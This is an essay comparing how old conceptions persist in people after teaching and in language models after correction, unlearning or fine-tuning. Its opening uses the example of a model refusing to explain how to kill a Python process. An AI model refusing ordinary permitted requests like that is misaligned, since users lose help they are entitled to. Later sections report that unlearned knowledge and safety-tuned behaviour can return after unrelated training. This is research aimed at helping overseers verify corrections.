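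A correction needs to say where the concept's boundary is. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) warns of "silent failure", in which a model with a loose definition produces plausible labels without raising the questions an expert would. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses prompts that combine a short definition with rules for what belongs in the category, what doesn't and how to decide tricky cases. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the overseer could write that a request is harmful if answering it would help someone hurt people, which includes shutting down a hospital's software but not stopping one's own.

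To check whether the model is using this definition or the ordinary meaning of the label, the overseer can reassign definitions to different labels, as *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) does. If the overseer swapped the definitions of "harmful" and "harmless", a model that followed them would label the Python question "harmful", while a model that relied on what it already associates with the words would still label it "harmless".

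After an overseer has made several corrections in one conversation, starting a new conversation with only the final version is probably safer than adding another correction. Under Darwiche and Pearl's rule, the result should be the same either way, but it wasn't for the models in *AGM-Bench*. A new conversation leaves out the retracted text, so the model doesn't have to ignore it.

A prompt corrects a model less reliably when other people can write to the model and argue with it, or when the model works alone for long periods and accumulates text that the overseer hasn't seen. The tests in which users pushed back may exaggerate this weakness, because they used false facts and the model's other knowledge supported the user. That knowledge would support a true correction, except where the mistaken concept is itself well established in the weights. In those cases the overseer would need to change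 the weights, but could first put the new definition in a prompt and test it on a few hundred cases, since a definition that covers the wrong cases is much easier to fix before training than after.

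## Old conceptions that survive a correct answer, in people and in models

Most adults know that the earth goes round the sun. But *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) reports that people often call this statement false when they have to judge it as fast as they can. Those who answer correctly take longer to do so than to confirm that the moon goes round the earth. Young children think the sun circles the earth, because that is what they see. The delay suggests that adults still have this childhood idea and that it interferes with their answers. If so, a learner can give the right answer while still holding the wrong conception, and the same might be true of a corrected model.

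### Timed judgements

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel devised a test with 200 short statements covering five ideas in each of ten subjects. The naive and scientific theories agree on half the statements, such as "rocks are composed of matter", which is true on both, and "numbers are composed of matter", which is false on both. They conflict on the other half. "Air is composed of matter" is true on the scientific theory but false on the naive one, because air seems like empty space. If learning science overwrote the naive theories, people should judge both kinds of statement equally fast.

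In Shtulman and Valcarcel's main study, published in 2012, 150 college students took almost half a second longer on average to judge the conflicting statements, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. Their 2011 paper, *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gives more detailed results for 65 students. In the first five subjects in the table, children usually replace the naive theory before age ten; in the other five, people replace it later or never.

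| Subject | Correct when theories agree | Correct when theories conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |
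| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 s |

The students' slow correct answers are stronger evidence that old conceptions survive than their wrong answers are. On evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than guessing when the theories conflicted, so many of them had probably never learned the science. But their correct answers were also slower when the theories conflicted, significantly so in every subject except inheritance.

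The students may have been slower on the conflicting statements because they knew those facts less well. Scientific American raises this objection and replies that the students with the best overall scores were especially slow on these statements, although better learning should have made them faster. However, some of these statements are also harder or more debatable than the ones they are paired with. To agree that cold pennies are denser than hot ones, a student has to know that metal expands when heated. The researchers count "fire is composed of matter" as false, although a flame consists largely of hot gas. A well-informed student might have good reason to hesitate over such statements.

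### Older adults and experts

Science that conflicts with intuition still slows people's correct answers decades after they learned it, which suggests that old ideas don't simply fade. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same 200 statements to 104 adults with an average age of 20 and 48 with an average age of 65. Conflict slowed correct answers by 0.36 seconds in the younger group and 0.69 seconds in the older group. Older people were slower overall, so the groups differ less when the delay is measured as a share of average response time (roughly 10% for the younger group and 12% for the older).

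Ten of the older participants were science professors. Conflict reduced their accuracy by 9 percentage points, compared with 20 for non-professors. It also slowed them less, by 0.46 seconds compared with 0.72, but with so few professors this difference could easily be due to chance. Shtulman and Young point out that many of the statements fell outside any one professor's field.

Other studies gave experts tasks closer to their own fields. In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked undergraduates and biology professors to decide quickly whether things were alive. Both groups had more trouble with plants than with animals, though the professors had less trouble than the students. *Toward a durable prevalence of scientific conceptions* (2017) tested preschoolers, school pupils and science teachers on floating and sinking, and found that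 misconceptions still interfered at higher levels of expertise. So expertise seems to weaken an old idea's influence without ending it.

Shtulman and Young tried to remove the delay by teaching. They had 138 students judge statements about life and about matter, then gave each student a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two subjects. Like a refutation text, the tutorial on matter explained that all matter has weight and takes up space, and rejected the idea that all matter can be seen or touched. Afterwards the students judged statements about new things. In the subject they had studied, their accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81% to 92%.

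Across both subjects, the delay fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell about as much in the subject the students hadn't studied, so practice with the task, not the tutorial, probably explains the change. Shtulman and Young report the same pattern in an earlier experiment with primary-school children, who became more accurate but no faster. These results fit the knowledge revision framework, in which a refutation leaves the old idea in memory. The tutorial lasted only seven minutes, and longer teaching might have done more to undo ideas that people have held since childhood.

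### Brain imaging and its limits

In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 25 physicists while they judged 128 statements, half about physics and half about biology. On the physics statements, they were right 96% of the time when the naive and scientific ideas agreed and 81% of the time when the ideas conflicted. They also took 0.64 seconds longer to respond when the ideas conflicted, and frontal brain areas that help people hold back a response were more active. The researchers interpret this to mean that even physicists have to suppress the naive idea.

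That interpretation depends on reverse inference, which means working backwards from brain activity to a mental process. The same areas are also active when people pay closer attention or keep more in mind, as they would with any harder question. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues recommend treating their findings with "considerable caution". They scanned no non-physicists for comparison. Conflict also slowed the physicists more in physics than in biology, where the delay was only 0.27 seconds. This is odd because their training should have weakened the naive ideas about physics most, but the two sets of statements weren't matched, so the comparison may not mean much.

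A study using a different method suggests that naive and scientific theories come to mind at about the same time, rather than the naive theory coming first and the scientific one overriding it. Feeney and Travers, in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tracked people's mouse movements as they answered 200 questions. People were again slower when the theories conflicted, but the path of the cursor showed no sign that naive theories influenced people any earlier than scientific ones did.

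### Potvin's account of competing conceptions

The education researcher Patrice Potvin argues in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching* (2017) that teaching adds a new conception and leaves the old one in place. In this account, the two conceptions compete, and the one that prevails can change with the context and with what the learner has studied recently. If a child solves a problem one day and fails it the next, the old conception may have become dominant again without the child having forgotten the lesson.

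Potvin compares a student's answers to an organism's visible features, which can change while its genes stay the same. A student may likewise change an answer without changing the underlying concept. Tests usually come soon after lessons, when the new idea may be at its strongest. Potvin recommends first making sure that students have the scientific idea available, then teaching them to recognise situations where the old idea fails, and then having them practise until the scientific idea reliably prevails. Researchers can also test this account, because if the taught idea survives a relapse, a student who studies it again should regain it faster than they first learned it.

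Some of Potvin's claims go beyond the evidence. He thinks coexistence rules out the view that learners reconstruct their old ideas, but a slow correct answer shows only that something interferes with it, which could be an intact theory or a few loose intuitions of the kind diSessa describes. Shtulman and Harrington favour intact theories, because the delay affected at least four of the five ideas in every subject and because scientists, who showed it too, are unlikely to have fragmented beliefs. But a physicist could have a coherent theory and still keep some old intuitions that are useful in everyday tasks like pushing furniture, such as the idea that more effort produces more result. Potvin also worries that discussing a misconception might strengthen it, but the large meta-analysis of refutation texts found no evidence that this is widespread.

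### Conditions under which old conceptions persist

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an old conception persists or returns. The evidence for them varies widely, and some of it concerns when an old conception resurfaces rather than why it survived.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Educated adults accept claims such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" when rushed, but tend to reject them otherwise | Strong, from experiments, but only for the old idea resurfacing |
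| Loss of mental control | People with Alzheimer's disease tend to judge the sun alive and flowers not alive, unlike healthy people of the same age | Moderate, because the disease may have other effects |
| Everyday usefulness | People talk about "sunrise", and coats feel as if they produce heat | Weak, since Shtulman and Harrington offer it as a possible explanation and didn't test it |
| Early learning | Naive theories form before science lessons begin | Mixed |
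| Links to other beliefs | In Chinn and Brewer's experiment, students who had read more evidence for a theory were less likely to abandon it | Indirect, because it concerns giving up a belief, not what remains afterwards |
| Too little spaced practice | Repetition spread over time improves memory | Indirect, and Potvin calls for tests on conceptual change |

Shtulman and Valcarcel expected a naive theory to interfere less if people had replaced it in childhood, since the scientific theory would have had longer to establish itself. Their accuracy results fit this slightly, as conflict between the two theories lowered students' accuracy by 19 percentage points in the early subjects and 23 in the late ones. The response times do not fit, because although Shtulman and Valcarcel state that the delay was longer in the late subjects, at 0.51 seconds against 0.38, the times they list for each subject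 give an average delay of only 0.30 seconds for the late group. When the subjects are grouped the same way, Shtulman and Harrington's younger adults also had a slightly longer delay in the early ones, mostly because of fractions. The age at which people replace an idea therefore has no clear effect on how much it slows them later.

### Removed knowledge that returns

Researchers can test whether old knowledge survives in a model more directly, by training the model further and checking whether the knowledge comes back. Most of this work concerns unlearning, which means training a model to remove particular knowledge, such as private information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out the test in two steps:

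$$f_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{U}(f_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{forget}}, D_{\text{retain}}), \qquad D_{\text{relearn}} \cap D_{\text{target}} = \emptyset$$

Here f_base is the original model, and the unlearning method U tries to remove what the model learned from D_forget while preserving what it learned from D_retain. The researchers then fine-tune the unlearned model on D_relearn, harmless data that contains none of D_target, the forgotten material they are checking for. If the model can produce that material again, the unlearning probably hid it rather than deleting it.

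Researchers first noticed some of these recoveries by accident. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), they removed a model's knowledge of certain news articles, but the model also seemed to get worse at answering questions in general. To repair this, they fine-tuned it on a general collection of instructions and answers. This restored both its general ability and its knowledge of the articles, although the new data was very unlikely to contain them.

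*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares further training on the removed material, on material the model was supposed to keep, and on unrelated material. Knowledge could return after training on any of the three. On one model, Yi-6B, the researchers also tried four methods that need no further training, including several kinds of prompt. None of the four restored the knowledge, so someone who could only question that model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

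A low score on simple questions can also be misleading. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearned models on questions that need one fact and others that combine several. Recovery was well above zero for single facts and, for five unlearning methods, usually higher for combined facts. The researchers think unlearning mostly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves its connections to other facts largely intact. If corrections work the same way, a model that has learned to say "whales are mammals" could still rely on the old classification on questions that require several steps.

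Unrelated training might restore removed knowledge for at least two reasons. It might disturb the weights more or less at random, which could be enough to undo a fragile change. Or it might reverse the changes that removed the knowledge, because that knowledge shares parts of the network with knowledge the model still uses. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared these explanations in networks that had learned logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause, trained the network on others, and measured what share of the resulting change in the weights reversed the erasure. The share was close to 1 in every setting, which favours the second explanation.

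In language models, the form of the text also seems to matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes recovery to similarity in sentence structure between the new training text and the forgotten text. As a defence, it proposes rewording the material during unlearning so that the removal doesn't depend on one sentence structure.

When a model again gives an answer it was made to forget, it may have kept the old knowledge, or it may have worked the answer out from other things it knows. The best control is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten material and then fine-tuned on the same harmless data. If this model also starts giving the answer, the answer didn't have to come from a hidden trace. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this control on knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between points in a mathematical space, rather than on language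 models. Forgotten facts still returned after an update that contained none of them. The paper also describes a 2026 experiment in which training image generators on other concepts brought back a concept that researchers had erased.

These studies are only indirect evidence about correcting a mistaken concept. Unlearning usually removes something true and puts nothing in its place, while a correction replaces a false idea with a better one. The better idea might keep the old one from returning, as Potvin hopes it will in students, or it might only hide the old one. Unlearning experiments can't show which of these happens.

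### Drift back towards earlier behaviour

Fine-tuned behaviour can also weaken when later training isn't aimed at it. One explanation is the elasticity theory, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that the theory treats a model as a way of compressing data, and measures how well model θ compresses a dataset D by

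$$\gamma_{p_\theta}^{D} = \frac{H(D)}{H_{p_\theta}(D)}$$

The top of the fraction is the entropy of the data, which is the smallest average number of bits that could encode it. The bottom is the average number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. A ratio of 1 would mean perfect compression. If the best possible code needed 2 bits per token and the model's needed 4, the ratio would be 0.5.

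According to the theory, when further training disturbs a model, its compression of the larger dataset influences its final behaviour far more than its compression of the smaller one. Models are pre-trained on far more text than is used to teach them good behaviour, so they should resist fine-tuning at first and later rebound towards their pre-trained behaviour. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more examples of good behaviour performed better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples.

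Training a model back to its original behaviour may not fully undo the earlier training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that researchers first fine-tuned towards a behaviour and then trained in the opposite direction until their behavioural scores matched the original model's. On every task, these models still gave the text from the first stage a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference generally grew with the amount of first-stage training. Models with more first-stage training also relearned the behaviour faster.

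This is close to Potvin's prediction that students will relearn a lesson faster after a relapse. It also shows that a pull towards pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because such a pull would not leave traces of the first stage. When a correction appears to have worn off, an overseer may therefore need less training to restore it than to teach it the first time.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) looks for the old behaviour inside a fine-tuned model. The researchers took activations from the model before fine-tuning and inserted them at a middle layer of the fine-tuned version. The remaining fine-tuned layers then produced the old behaviour. Those layers had evidently kept the ability to turn the old activations into the old answers, even though the fine-tuned model no longer gave those answers by itself.

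However, the old activations came from a different copy of the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still computes them on its own. A person whose thoughts were replaced with their younger self's would presumably also give childish answers. The researchers suggest measuring how deep in the network inserting old activations can still reverse a behaviour, and looking for training methods that make it harder to reverse.

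### How far the comparison with people goes

In both people and models, a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the old conception is gone. It can return when a person is rushed or when a model is trained on something else. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' gravity model used its false law to solve problems but rejected it on review. In all these cases, the way to find the old idea is to change the test conditions, because repeating the question may just produce the same correct answer.

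The evidence from response times has no direct equivalent in a model. A language model normally does the same amount of computation for each token, so a single pass through its layers doesn't slow down when ideas it has learned conflict. A model that reasons in writing can take longer, but it may write more for many reasons besides such a conflict.

The probability the model gives to each answer might be a better substitute. Researchers could give a model Shtulman and Valcarcel's statements and check whether it assigns a lower probability to the correct answer for "air is composed of matter" than for "rocks are composed of matter", even when it gets both right. The objection to the human study would apply here too, since the model might simply have learned the fact about air less well. Researchers could also use linear probes and similar tools to look for the naive answer in the activations,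 but finding it there would not prove that it influences the model's output.

Relapse also works differently in people and in models. Between lessons, a student keeps seeing the sun rise and feeling warm in a coat, and these experiences may unnoticeably strengthen the old ideas. A model's weights stay the same between training runs, so a correction in them can't fade with time. But the old answer can return when the prompt changes or when someone trains the model again, even for an unrelated purpose. The overseer therefore needs to retest the correction after every later stage of training.

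An overseer can also test a model for a hidden misconception before release, in a way that no teacher can test a student. Suppose a model used to classify whales as fish and now gives the right answers. The overseer could train a spare copy on unrelated material, such as cookery and contract law, and then ask the copy how whales breathe. For comparison, a second model that never had the misconception should get the same training and the same question. If only the corrected copy starts to mention gills, the correction had hidden the old idea without removing it. If neither does, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, since training on text with a different sentence structure might still bring the misconception back.
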